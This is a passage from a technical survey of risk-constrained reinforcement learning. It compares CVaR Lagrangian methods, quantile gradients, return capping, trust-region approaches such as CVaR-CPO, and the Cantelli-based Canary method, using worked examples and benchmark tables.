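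For episodes with many steps, one can fix ν and add the remaining allowance to the state. The limit then applies to the mean of a penalty at the end of the episode, and the larger state gives the policy the memory it needs, so the gap closes. The drawbacks are that one must search over ν and that the penalty is sparse.

More than one policy can optimize the Lagrangian even when the duality gap is zero. In the last column of the table, every p has the same value, including the unsafe p = 1, so the algorithm still has to select a policy that meets the limit.

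Duality gaps also arise in other constrained problems. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) derives a gap for an agent that must satisfy a constraint under the worst of several possible transition rules. The gap is zero when only one rule is possible.

### A duality theorem for optimized certainty equivalents

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, turn the idea of a fixed ν into a theorem. It covers optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that for costs have the form

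ρ(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[g(Z − ν)] }

This is CVaR when g(x) = (x)⁺/ε, the mean when g(x) = x, and the logarithm of the mean of e^Z when g(x) = eˣ − 1. The last choice gives extreme costs exponentially more weight.

In Lee and colleagues' constraint, Z is the cost of a single step. They draw a random time T, equal to t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and measure the risk of the cost at that step. The resulting distribution over states and actions is the discounted visitation distribution. For a fixed ν, the penalty then splits into steps, and the agent solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward

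r − λ( ν + (c − ν)⁺/ε − d )

where d now limits the per-step CVaR. The policy needs no memory of past costs.

For a fixed ν, bounded rewards and costs, and some policy that meets the limit with room to spare, Paternain and colleagues' theorem applies and there is no gap. Lee and colleagues then maximise over ν outside the dual problem:

max over ν of min over λ of max over policies of L

This equals the best safe value if the best ν lies in a closed interval of more than one point and the Slater condition holds for every ν in that interval. In the risky-action example, the condition holds for ν from about −2.8 up to just below 25, so the best ν, 0, qualifies. If a neural network can only approximate the policies, the loss is proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ. Nobody knows the interval in advance, and Lee and colleagues search over all plausible ν from a reasonable starting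 value.

They leave open whether the gap always closes when ν is optimised together with the policy, inside the dual problem. A one-state example shows that it does not. At each step, the agent chooses between an action with reward 1 and cost 100 and an action with zero reward and zero cost. With ε = 0.1 and d = 25, it can take the costly action in at most 2.5% of steps, so its mean reward is at most 0.025 per step. The dual value is 0.25, by the same calculation as before. The maximisation over ν therefore has to stay outside the dual problem.

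Lee and colleagues' algorithm wraps PPO. In each round, PPO improves the policy on the modified reward while λ and ν stay fixed. The algorithm then collects new episodes with the improved policy and takes one gradient step in λ and one in ν. Lee and colleagues prove convergence to a nearly stationary point, assuming that the policy is close to optimal in every round. Their bound on the number of rounds can grow with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerance may take 256 times as many rounds.

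The proof also assumes that the best achievable Lagrangian changes smoothly with λ and ν. In the risky-action example with ν = 0, it has a corner at the right λ, where the best policy switches from p = 1 to p = 0. Lee and colleagues suggest smoothing such corners with small random changes to λ and ν.

### What the experiments test

Lee and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium tasks with ε = 0.3 and added a little noise to every action. In four navigation tasks, they set the limit to zero and averaged the last ten evaluation episodes.

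| Task | PPO cost | PPO reward | Constrained cost | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 24.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 60.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 21.9 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.4 |

The constrained agent kept much of its reward in Circle and Goal and gained some in Push. However, these tasks do not test tail control, because when costs cannot be negative, a CVaR limit of zero and a mean limit of zero both require that costs never occur. The PPO baseline has no constraint, so the table cannot show that a CVaR limit works better than a mean limit. Every episode began from the same state, which makes hazards easier to avoid. Ten episodes without cost are also too few to rule out rare violations. If one episode in five had a cost, all ten would still be free of cost 11% of the time.

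Four further tasks limited the average speed of simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots in their fastest 30% of steps. After up to 18 million training steps, ν had settled at the speed the robot exceeded in 30% of steps, as the CVaR formula predicts. These tasks do test the tail constraint, but again without a comparison to a limit on mean speed.

### Per-step risk and rare disasters

A per-step limit does not distinguish between costs spread over many episodes and costs concentrated in a few. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, episodes last 1,000 steps and all steps count equally. One policy has 25 unsafe steps in every episode. Another has 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others. Under both policies, 2.5% of steps are unsafe, so the per-step CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 0.25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is 25 under the first policy and 250 under the second.

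For costs of 0 or 1, the per-step CVaR is the share of unsafe steps divided by ε, capped at 1. Limiting it to any d below 1 is the same as limiting the mean per-step cost to εd. On most Safety Gym tasks, a per-step CVaR constraint would therefore be a stricter mean constraint, with the weakness described in the first section.

The tail fraction ε also refers to steps rather than episodes. If one episode in ten contains a single crash with a cost of 100, the worst tenth of episodes averages 100. But only one step in 10,000 is a crash, so the per-step CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 0.1. To focus on the crashes, the designer would have to set ε near 0.0001, and the agent would need far more data to estimate that tail.

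Discounting further reduces the weight of late steps. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half the total weight. Lee and colleagues point out that, as ε approaches zero, the per-step limit applies to the worst cost at any time, however late. A disaster at step 1,000 would barely affect a discounted episode total. But the per-step limit does not have this effect at ε = 0.3, because step 1,000 has a weight of only about 0.0000004.

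A per-step risk constraint suits harm that depends on a single moment, such as excessive speed or force. Its Lagrangian has the better guarantee, but it constrains the wrong distribution for a designer who wants to limit the damage in the worst tenth of a robot's missions, because it applies to the harm at each step rather than the total over a mission.

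## Wasted samples and vanishing gradients: adding quantile gradients to CVaR

Even if the Lagrangian has the right solution, an algorithm needs a usable gradient to reach it. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) try to fix problems with the sampled CVaR gradient of Tamar and colleagues. They maximise the CVaR of reward and have no cost constraint, so the tail here consists of the episodes with the lowest reward. But a CVaR Lagrangian uses the same estimator for its penalty, where it has the same problems.

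With F⁻¹(u) now the quantile function of the reward return R, the objective and its gradient are

CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du,  with u running from 0 to ε

∇CVaR = −(1/ε) E[(VaR − R)⁺ g],  with VaR = F⁻¹(ε)

### Wasted episodes and ignored successes

Only episodes with a return below the VaR contribute to this gradient, so at ε = 0.05 the algorithm discards 95% of its data. Luo and Delage collect 20 episodes per update, so at ε = 0.1 at most two influence the CVaR gradient. Tangri and Calliess put the effective sample size at εN. The next section covers how the noise grows as ε shrinks.

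The discarded episodes are also the successful ones, and an excellent episode gets the same zero weight as one just above the VaR. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze where reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. The long route avoids the guard and has the better CVaR at ε = 0.05.

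With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent never learned the long route, even with 400 episodes per update. It sometimes took that route in up to half of its episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%.

### When the gradient is exactly zero

In most of those updates, the worst 5% were all episodes in which the agent neither met the guard nor reached the goal, and so lost the full 32 points. The VaR was then also −32, so (VaR − R)⁺ was zero for every episode.

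The CVaR itself is flat there, so a better estimate of its gradient would not help. At ε = 0.05, the CVaR is −32 whether 90% or 10% of episodes fail with a return of −32. It starts to improve only once fewer than 5% of episodes fail.

Suppose a fraction β of episodes shares the lowest return, with β above ε. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping this plateau within n updates of N episodes is at most

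n · exp(−2N(β − ε)²)

For β = 0.25, ε = 0.05, N = 400 and a million updates, this bound is less than one in ten million. Larger batches lower it, because escape depends on a batch with unusually few failures.

Untrained agents tend to fail the same way every time, so flat tails are common early in training. They also occur with costs. If an episode ends at the first collision, with a cost of 1, all failed episodes cost the same, and the CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 1 whether the agent crashes in half of its episodes or in a fifth of them.

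A zero CVaR gradient only stops learning in the maze, but in a Lagrangian the reward term still changes the policy. The policy can therefore move towards more risk however large λ grows, as in the risky-action example when p > 0.5.

Greenberg and colleagues' own remedy starts with a tail fraction of 1 and reduces it to ε over the first 80% of training. With this schedule alone, the agent learned the risky short route. It learned the long route only when the algorithm also generated extra episodes in which the guard appeared often or imposed a large penalty. Generating such episodes requires a simulator whose hazards the designer can control.

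### Learning quantiles from every step

Luo and Delage's remedy depends on a property of quantiles that CVaR lacks. Maximising the quantile at level u means finding the highest target z that the agent can reach with probability at least 1 − u. After a reward r, the remaining target is (z − r)/γ, and the best continuation is the one most likely to reach it. The agent can therefore solve the problem step by step, provided it keeps track of its target.

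Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, express this as an equation for q(s, u, a), the best achievable u-quantile of future reward after action a in state s:

q(s, u, a) = the u-quantile of r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, U, a′)

U is a quantile level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Evaluating a quantile function at U gives a random draw from its distribution, so the right-hand side needs only sampled steps and no model of the environment. The algorithm fits q with a smoothed quantile regression loss. Every step is useful training data, whether its episode went well or badly.

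Suppose an episode begins with a reward of 0 or 10, each with probability ½. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. For this choice alone, the best achievable quantile is 5 for levels below 0.2 and 12 above. For the whole episode, the equation gives 5 for levels below 0.1 and 12 for levels from 0.1 to 0.5. An agent maximising the 0.3-quantile therefore has a target of 12, so it gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the certain 5 after a first reward of 10.

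The same example shows why CVaR is harder. Averaging the best achievable quantile at each level over the worst 30% gives (0.1 · 5 + 0.2 · 12)/0.3 ≈ 9.7. The best possible CVaR is only 8, because after a first reward of 0 a policy would have to choose the certain 5 for the lowest levels and the gamble for the others. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a popular step-by-step method for CVaR can return a suboptimal policy no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a gap between the method's value function and the policy's true CVaR.

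### The combined gradient

Luo and Delage maximise

(1 − ω) · CVaR + ω · (average of F⁻¹(u) for u between 0 and ε)

with a weight ω between 0 and 1. By definition, the average of the tail quantiles is the CVaR, so the objective is the same for every ω. Only the way of estimating its gradient changes.

The policy depends only on the current state. Alongside it, the algorithm trains a critic v(s, u), which predicts the quantiles of future reward under the current policy. For each episode, it draws a starting level u between 0 and ε and takes v(s, u) at the start state as the target. After each reward, it computes the remaining target and finds the lowest level u at which v(s′, u) reaches it. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is

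A = u − P( r + γv(s′, U) < v(s, u) )

This is positive if the action makes missing the target less likely than u. The update is then

θ ← θ + η( (1 − ω)G₁ + ωG₂ )

where G₁ is the sampled CVaR gradient and G₂ is the average over all episodes of Σₜ Aₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ). Successful episodes therefore contribute through G₂.

G₂ can help only because it is not the exact gradient, so the identity between the two halves of the objective does not explain the benefit. That identity makes their exact gradients equal, and in a flat tail both are zero.

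Luo and Delage do not analyse this case, but their formula suggests that errors in the critic's estimate can shift the policy towards success. Suppose 70% of episodes fail and return −100, the rest succeed and return 10, and u = 0.05. If the critic's estimate is −99, slightly too high, a failure has an advantage of 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 and a success has 0.05, so the policy shifts towards success. If the estimate is −100 or lower, both have an advantage of 0.05 and the update averages to zero. Quantile regression makes the estimate fluctuate around −100, so some updates favour the successes. The smoothed version of the loss also gives an outcome more credit the further it exceeds the target.

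Because G₂ is not exact, ω must eventually reach zero to preserve the original objective. Luo and Delage start with ω = 0.5 and reduce it to zero during training in two of their three tasks, so the last updates follow the ordinary CVaR gradient. In the third task, the maze, they keep it at 0.5. They leave open whether the quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting policy.

The average over the tail is also coarse in practice. The critic has ten levels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, and the algorithm rounds each starting level to one of them. If it rounds to the nearest, every episode in the maze, where ε = 0.1, starts at 0.05. G₂ then targets a single quantile, and only G₁ accounts for the outcomes beyond it.

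### Mixing policies and capping returns

Luo and colleagues combine two policies in an earlier remedy:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

The risk-neutral policy πⁿ maximises mean reward and learns from all stored episodes. The CVaR gradient trains only π′ and the weight w(s). Because πⁿ often reaches the goal, returns in the tail are no longer all the same, so the CVaR gradient does not vanish. In a maze where the safe and risky routes differ mainly at the start, w(s) became large only near the start. The method suits problems where caution matters in a few states and the risk-neutral action is right everywhere else.

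*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but caps its return. It maximises E[min(R, K)], where K is the cap, and proves that this gives a CVaR-optimal policy if K is the VaR of such a policy. The proof amounts to the minimum formula with ν held fixed, because min(R, K) = K − (K − R)⁺. The cap can also be applied at each step t by giving the agent min(Rₜ, K) − min(Rₜ₋₁, K), where Rₜ is the reward accumulated up to step t.

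The method gains from its critic, which learns from the per-step rewards, and from the position of the cap. Keeping the capped episodes does not by itself change the average gradient, because adding a constant to every return leaves a policy gradient unchanged. A cap at the current policy's VaR would bring back the zero gradient, so Mead and colleagues move the cap K gradually towards the current VaR but never let it fall below a minimum, usually set slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. Successes then score more than failures when the tail is flat.

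In their version of the guarded maze, the agent learned the safe route in all six training runs with return capping and in two of six with a PPO version of the CVaR gradient. With the plain CVaR gradient, it never reached the goal. In both of their mazes, however, setting the minimum cap to the optimal policy's VaR, the value in the theorem, led the agent to the risky route. A lower cap worked better because, at first, it made the agent indifferent to the length of the route.

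### Comparing the remedies

Luo and Delage compared all three remedies, using ten training runs per method and 20 episodes per update, and reported the results as learning curves. In the maze, the shortcut crosses a cell that adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft receives a random extra reward, with a standard deviation of 100, for landing on the right. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 affects each step to the right of a line.

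| Task | ε | CVaR gradient alone | Return capping | CVaR and quantile gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.1 | No reasonable policy | High reward, safe route in some runs only | Quickly settled on the safe route |
| LunarLander | 0.2 | Slower to reach high reward | High reward, less consistent left landing | Nearly always landed left, highest CVaR |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.2 | Slow, but avoided the noise | High reward, did not reliably avoid the noise | High reward and avoided the noise |

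The mixture policy improved only slightly on the CVaR gradient in LunarLander. In InvertedPendulum, it learned faster than the CVaR gradient but more slowly than the other remedies. Luo and Delage did not test it in the maze. They also tested the method from *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024), which weights each step's reward by its predicted contribution to the tail. It failed in the maze and in LunarLander. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) has since proposed a Q-learning method that also learns from all episodes.

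The quantile gradient did best in every task, but parts of the comparison favoured it. In the maze, return capping used the optimal policy's VaR as its cap, a setting that had worked badly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. In LunarLander and InvertedPendulum, the noise has a mean of zero, so a policy can avoid it without reducing the mean reward. Mead and colleagues had already noted this weakness in LunarLander and added 70 points for landing on the risky side. In that harder version, return capping learned to land on the left, while the mixture policy ended up risk-neutral.

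Luo and Delage also did not test whether another dense signal would work as well as the quantile gradient. They excluded Greenberg and colleagues' method because it requires control of the environment, but gradually lowering the tail fraction does not require that control. An ordinary reward gradient that fades out during training would have been a useful comparison.

### Which remedies work under a cost constraint

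None of these papers tests its remedy in a Lagrangian with a cost constraint, so what follows is inference from their formulas.

The mixture policy does not transfer as published, because its risk-neutral part would maximise reward regardless of cost. In the risky-action example that means p = 1, well inside the range where the constraint is flat. Mixing in a cautious policy would work better. If the current policy has p = 0.8, following an always-safe policy 40% of the time would lower p to 0.48, where the constraint has a gradient again. The designer would need to have a safe policy already, but for some robots standing still would be enough.

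The quantile gradient partly transfers to the constrained problem. A distributional cost critic can supply the cost quantiles between 1 − ε and 1, and the algorithm can subtract λ times the resulting gradient. TQPO already does something similar with one quantile of whole-episode cost. But Hau and colleagues' equation finds the policy with the best quantile, not the most rewarding policy within a limit. An inexact cost gradient also distorts the trade-off between reward and cost. If λ responds to measured costs, the policy may still meet the limit but earn less reward than it could. Reducing ω to zero before λ settles would therefore be sensible.

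Return capping transfers most directly because the penalty (C − ν)⁺ already has the required form. The algorithm only has to stop ν from rising to the VaR of a bad policy. Choosing the cap is the difficult part in reward maximisation, but here the cost limit d provides one. Any policy with a CVaR of at most d also has a VaR of at most d, so ν never needs to exceed d. Whenever the CVaR is above d, some episodes have costs above d, and capping ν at d keeps the penalty on those episodes positive.

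In the risky-action example with d = 20 and p = 0.8, ν would otherwise settle at 100 and the penalty would vanish. With ν held at 20, the CVaR formula gives 20 + 0.2p · 80/0.1 = 20 + 160p, whose slope in θ is 160 · 0.16 = 25.6. The reward's slope is 0.16, so any λ above 0.00625 moves the policy towards the safe action. Chow and colleagues' algorithm already keeps ν within a preset range, so it only needs the top of that range set to d.

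Chow and colleagues' single penalty at the end of the episode could also be split into per-step penalties, as a counterpart to Mead and colleagues' per-step rewards. Without discounting, the agent would receive no penalty until its accumulated cost passes ν, and then λ/ε for each further unit of cost. The total would be the same, but the critic would receive each penalty as soon as the cost occurs. The policy and the critic would still need the accumulated cost as an input.

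## Very small violation probabilities: CVaR-CPO and Canary

Most of the experiments so far used tail fractions between 0.05 and 0.5. Preventing a catastrophe requires a much smaller ε, where tail estimates are noisiest because they depend on so few episodes. Only two of 100 episodes belong to the worst 2%, for example. A bad estimate can lead to an update that makes the policy more dangerous, and the error may become apparent only after further catastrophes. Trust-region methods reduce this risk by limiting how far each update can move the policy.

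### Limiting each policy update

CPO, a baseline in several earlier comparisons, is the standard trust-region method for a limit on mean cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to come close to meeting the limit, and not only the final one. The algorithm must therefore judge a new policy π′ before running it, using data from the current policy π. It predicts

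mean cost of π′ ≈ E[C] + Σₜ γᵗ E[A꜀(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here E[C] is the mean cost of π, and A꜀ is the cost advantage of an action under π. The actions in the sum come from π′, but the states still come from π.

Suppose a robot turns onto a ledge with probability 0.1, and once there hurries with probability 0.1. Hurrying on the ledge has a cost of 100, so the mean cost is 1. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, for a true mean cost of 4. CPO's formula predicts 3, because it adds 1 for the more frequent turns and 1 for the more frequent hurrying but misses the extra hurrying on the extra visits to the ledge. This error is proportional to the product of the two changes in probability, so as the changes get smaller, it shrinks much faster than they do.

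Each update therefore maximises the predicted reward under two conditions: the predicted cost is at most d, and the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true mean cost of the new policy is then at most

d + √(2δ) · γG/(1 − γ)²

where G is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring sign. In practice, CPO treats the reward and the cost as linear in θ and the divergence as quadratic. It then solves for the price of cost afresh in every update, so no slowly moving multiplier can overshoot. If no policy within the trust region meets the limit, a recovery step lowers the cost and disregards the reward.

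The bound is loose, allowing an excess of 1,400 times G when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. It also assumes exact advantages, which CPO has to estimate. In Yang and colleagues' PointGoal test, CPO ended with a mean cost of 43 under a limit of 25. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit at every step, but its steps would be too small to be useful.

### From a limit on the mean to a limit on the tail

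*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) extends CPO to CVaR with the Gaussian formula from the first version of WCSAC. The algorithm predicts the new policy's CVaR from the mean and the mean square of its cost. A theorem in the paper bounds the new CVaR by this prediction plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. The algorithm drops that term and relies on the trust region to keep it small.

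Dropping it does more harm here than in CPO, because part of the term shrinks only in proportion to the policy change. TRC predicts the mean square using the square of the remaining cost and omits the interaction between the remaining cost and the cost so far. For example, a further cost of 10 raises the squared total by 100 if the episode has cost nothing yet and by 30² − 20² = 500 if it has already cost 20, but TRC counts 100 in both cases.

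*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) introduces TRC's successor, the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC). SDAC learns the quantiles of the remaining cost, but uses them only to compute a mean and standard deviation for the same Gaussian formula. It therefore discards the shape of the tail and probably shares TRC's omission. Two other changes are more useful. The critic's training targets combine one-step predictions with longer stretches of recorded cost, which reduces bias. When a policy violates several constraints, the recovery step works on all of them at once.

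On four Safety Gym tasks with five training runs each, SDAC at ε = 0.25 met the cost threshold every time and had on average 1.78 times fewer violations during training than the next-best method. WCSAC's costs barely changed with ε in these tests. Kim and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC averaging the CVaR over many states, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that such an average can be close to the plain mean.

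CVaR-CPO does not need the Gaussian assumption. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the state, bound the difference in CVaR between two policies, and estimate the required value function from the quantiles of a learned cost distribution. With the tools already introduced, such an update takes the following form. With ν fixed at the current VaR and the remaining allowance b in the state, CPO's prediction applies to the expected excess E[(C − ν)⁺]. A critic with K quantiles qᵢ estimates the excess after an action as

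W(s, b, a) ≈ (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ(s, b, a) − b)⁺

Subtracting the policy's average W in that state gives an excess advantage A_W, and the trust-region problem has the constraint

ν + (1/ε)( E[(C − ν)⁺] + Σₜ γᵗ E[A_W(sₜ, bₜ, aₜ)] ) ≤ d

Suppose the allowance in some state is 6 and the critic has ten quantiles. For one action, nine are 0 and one is 20, while for another, all ten are 5. The first action has the lower mean, 2 against 5, but its expected excess over the allowance is 14/10 = 1.4, while the second has none. If every episode reached this state with this allowance, switching from the second action to the first would add 1.4/0.02 = 70 to the left side of the constraint at ε = 0.02. The true CVaR would rise by much less, because no episode would end more than 14 above ν.

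Holding ν fixed during the update can therefore make the algorithm too cautious, but it cannot by itself make a policy that violates the constraint appear to satisfy it. However, CPO's error bound is also divided by ε, so at ε = 0.02 the permitted overshoot in CVaR is 50 times that in the expected excess.

A trust region does not solve the problem of flat tails from the previous section either. In the risky-action example, the gradient of the CVaR is zero at p = 0.8, so even the recovery step has no direction to follow.

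### Canary: a limit from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess replace the tail estimate with a bound. Their method, Canary, aims to keep P(C > d) at or below ε, and uses only the mean m and standard deviation σ of the episode cost. The bound is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

P(C − m ≥ x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²),  for x > 0

The proof starts from the fact that C − m ≥ x implies (C − m + k)² ≥ (x + k)² for any k ≥ 0. A non-negative quantity with mean M is at least L with probability at most M/L. Since (C − m + k)² has mean σ² + k², the probability that C − m ≥ x is at most (σ² + k²)/(x + k)². This bound is smallest at k = σ²/x, which gives the inequality.

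Now set x = d − m and require the bound to be at most ε. Rearranging gives σ²(1/ε − 1) ≤ (d − m)², or

m + √(1/ε − 1) · σ ≤ d

TRC and SDAC use a constraint of the same form with a smaller factor in front of σ:

| Tail fraction ε | Factor in the Gaussian CVaR formula | Factor from Cantelli's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 31.6 |

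For the 90/10 costs at ε = 0.1, Cantelli's bound is 10 + 3 · 30 = 100, which equals the true CVaR. The Gaussian formula gives 63. Two-valued costs like these are the worst case the inequality must cover. At ε = 0.02, however, the bound is 10 + 7 · 30 = 220, although no episode costs more than 100.

The bound is never below the CVaR, so every policy that meets Canary's limit also meets the CVaR limit, and therefore the probability limit. This can sacrifice a lot of reward. In the risky-action example with d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the probability limit allows the risky action up to 50% of the time, the CVaR limit up to 10%, and Cantelli's limit up to 2.1%.

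In return, Cantelli's bound has a nonzero gradient where the CVaR is flat. At p = 0.8, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 36.7, which gives a bound of 126. The bound falls as the risky action becomes rarer, so a recovery step would move the policy in the right direction.

### Making the second moment learnable

CPO's prediction requires a sum of per-step costs, and the square of the episode cost is not one. Canary makes it one by tracking y, the cost accumulated so far. Without discounting,

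C² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

If an episode has costs of 3 and then 4, the first step contributes 9 and the second contributes 16 + 2 · 3 · 4 = 40, for a total of 49 = 7². Tangri and Calliess call the term in brackets the augmented cost. With y in the state, a critic can learn the expected sum of augmented costs as it would for any other cost. With discounting, the state also includes γᵗ. Because y records past costs, Canary keeps the interaction that TRC omits.

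The algorithm works with the squared form of the constraint,

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (d − m)² ≤ 0

together with a separate limit m ≤ d. Without that second limit, a policy that cost 200 in every episode would pass at d = 150, because its variance is zero. If no policy within the trust region can meet both limits, Canary lowers the mean until m ≤ d is within reach, and then lowers B. Neither of these recovery steps considers reward.

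Variance has a drawback as a safety measure, because unusually cheap episodes increase it too. The gradient of B multiplies each episode's score by

(1/ε − 1)C² + 2(d − m/ε)C

With ε = 0.02, d = 150 and m = 50, this weight is 49C² − 4,700C. It is lowest at a cost of about 48 and has the same value at costs of 0 and about 96. When the constraint is active, the update therefore favours consistent costs near the mean and discourages zero-cost episodes.

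Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to B. The extended bound has the same factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite at γ = 1. Their experiments do not discount costs (γ = 1), so the theorem gives no guarantee for the runs they report.

### How the noise grows as ε shrinks

The main argument for Canary concerns noise in the constraint estimate. Tangri and Calliess compare constraints by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. If an algorithm estimates the violation probability p as the share of N episodes whose cost exceeds d, the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N and relative variance (1 − p)/(pN). With p = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the typical error is 31% of the true value.

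For the other constraints too, estimates of the constraint value and its policy gradient have a relative variance on the order of one divided by the number of episodes that contribute to the estimate. In the table, f is the share of episodes with any cost, and the last column uses N = 1,000, ε = 0.02, p = 0.01 and f = 1.

| Constraint | Contributing episodes | Relative variance | Number in the example |
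|---|---|---|---|
| Violation indicator | Cost above d | 1/(pN) | 10 |
| CVaR | Cost above the VaR | 1/(εN) | 20 |
| Cantelli | Any cost | 1/(fN) | 1,000 |

As ε shrinks, the CVaR estimate has fewer episodes to work with, and so does the indicator as the policy becomes safer. The Cantelli estimate keeps all its episodes as long as most of them have some cost. Measurements on a small grid task matched this pattern. The result rests on several assumptions:

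- Costs are non-negative, the limit and the VaR are positive, and no positive share of episodes costs exactly the VaR.
- Contributing episodes do not differ too much from one another. The mean square of their contributions is at most a constant times the squared mean, and the same constant must serve for every ε, p and f.
- In the Cantelli constraint, the terms for the mean and the mean square do not nearly cancel.
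- The gap between a constraint's value and its limit stays in proportion to the part that the algorithm estimates from samples.

The last assumption can fail in a way that helps CVaR. If costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average excess over the VaR is only ε/2. With a fixed gap to the limit, the value of the constraint therefore becomes easier to estimate as ε falls, but its gradient does not.

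Canary's advantage disappears when costs are rare. If only 1% of episodes have any cost and ε = 0.02, the VaR is 0, and the CVaR and Cantelli estimates both rely on the same ten informative episodes in every 1,000. Costs are often this rare in tasks where the only cost is a collision, once the policy is reasonably safe.

Frequent costs alone are not enough, because the second assumption must also hold. Suppose every episode costs 1 except one in 1,000, which costs 1,000. Then f = 1, but the rare episode contributes almost all of the mean square, and the relative variance of the mean-square estimate is about 1,000/N. A batch of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimated standard deviation is 0. Canary's stability therefore requires routine costs that help predict the disaster, as battery use does for an empty battery but not for a rare part failure.

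### Three tasks with a 2% limit

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary at ε = 0.02 on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses. PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 for every visit to an icy tile. The cost limits were 150, 100 and 5.5, respectively.

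The baselines were unconstrained PPO, CPO with the violation indicator as its cost, CVaR-CPO, and CPPO, a Lagrangian CVaR method from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022). Violation rates and rewards are averages over the second half of training. A run counts as safe if its violation rate is at most 2%.

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Safe runs | Reward |
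|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO, indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO, indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
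| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | CPO, indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its clearest success was on EcoAnt, where all 30 of its runs were safe and the other methods had one safe run in total. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many safe runs as Canary. On IcyLake, Canary had 26 safe runs to CVaR-CPO's 16, but its unsafe runs were worse. The reported spread between runs implies that at least one of Canary's four unsafe runs broke the limit in at least about 9% of its episodes.

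CPPO's result on IcyLake looks like an example of the flat-tail problem. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings, and all ended with violation rates between 32% and 37%. Raising the multiplier to its maximum made no difference.

CVaR-CPO's result on EcoAnt needs another explanation, because a violation rate above 2% means its policies must have been violating their own CVaR limit. Noisy tail estimates could be the reason, but so could the small cost-distribution critic, which had layers of 64 units against 256 in the main networks, or the lack of tuning, since Tangri and Calliess did not tune CVaR-CPO (or Canary). Zhang and colleagues report that CVaR-CPO satisfied its constraints on their own control tasks.

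### What the safety cost in reward

Canary earned about a third less than CVaR-CPO on EcoAnt (81 versus 123) and 28% less on IcyLake. On PointGoal, the difference of 2.4 is close to the uncertainty in CVaR-CPO's average, so it may be due to chance.

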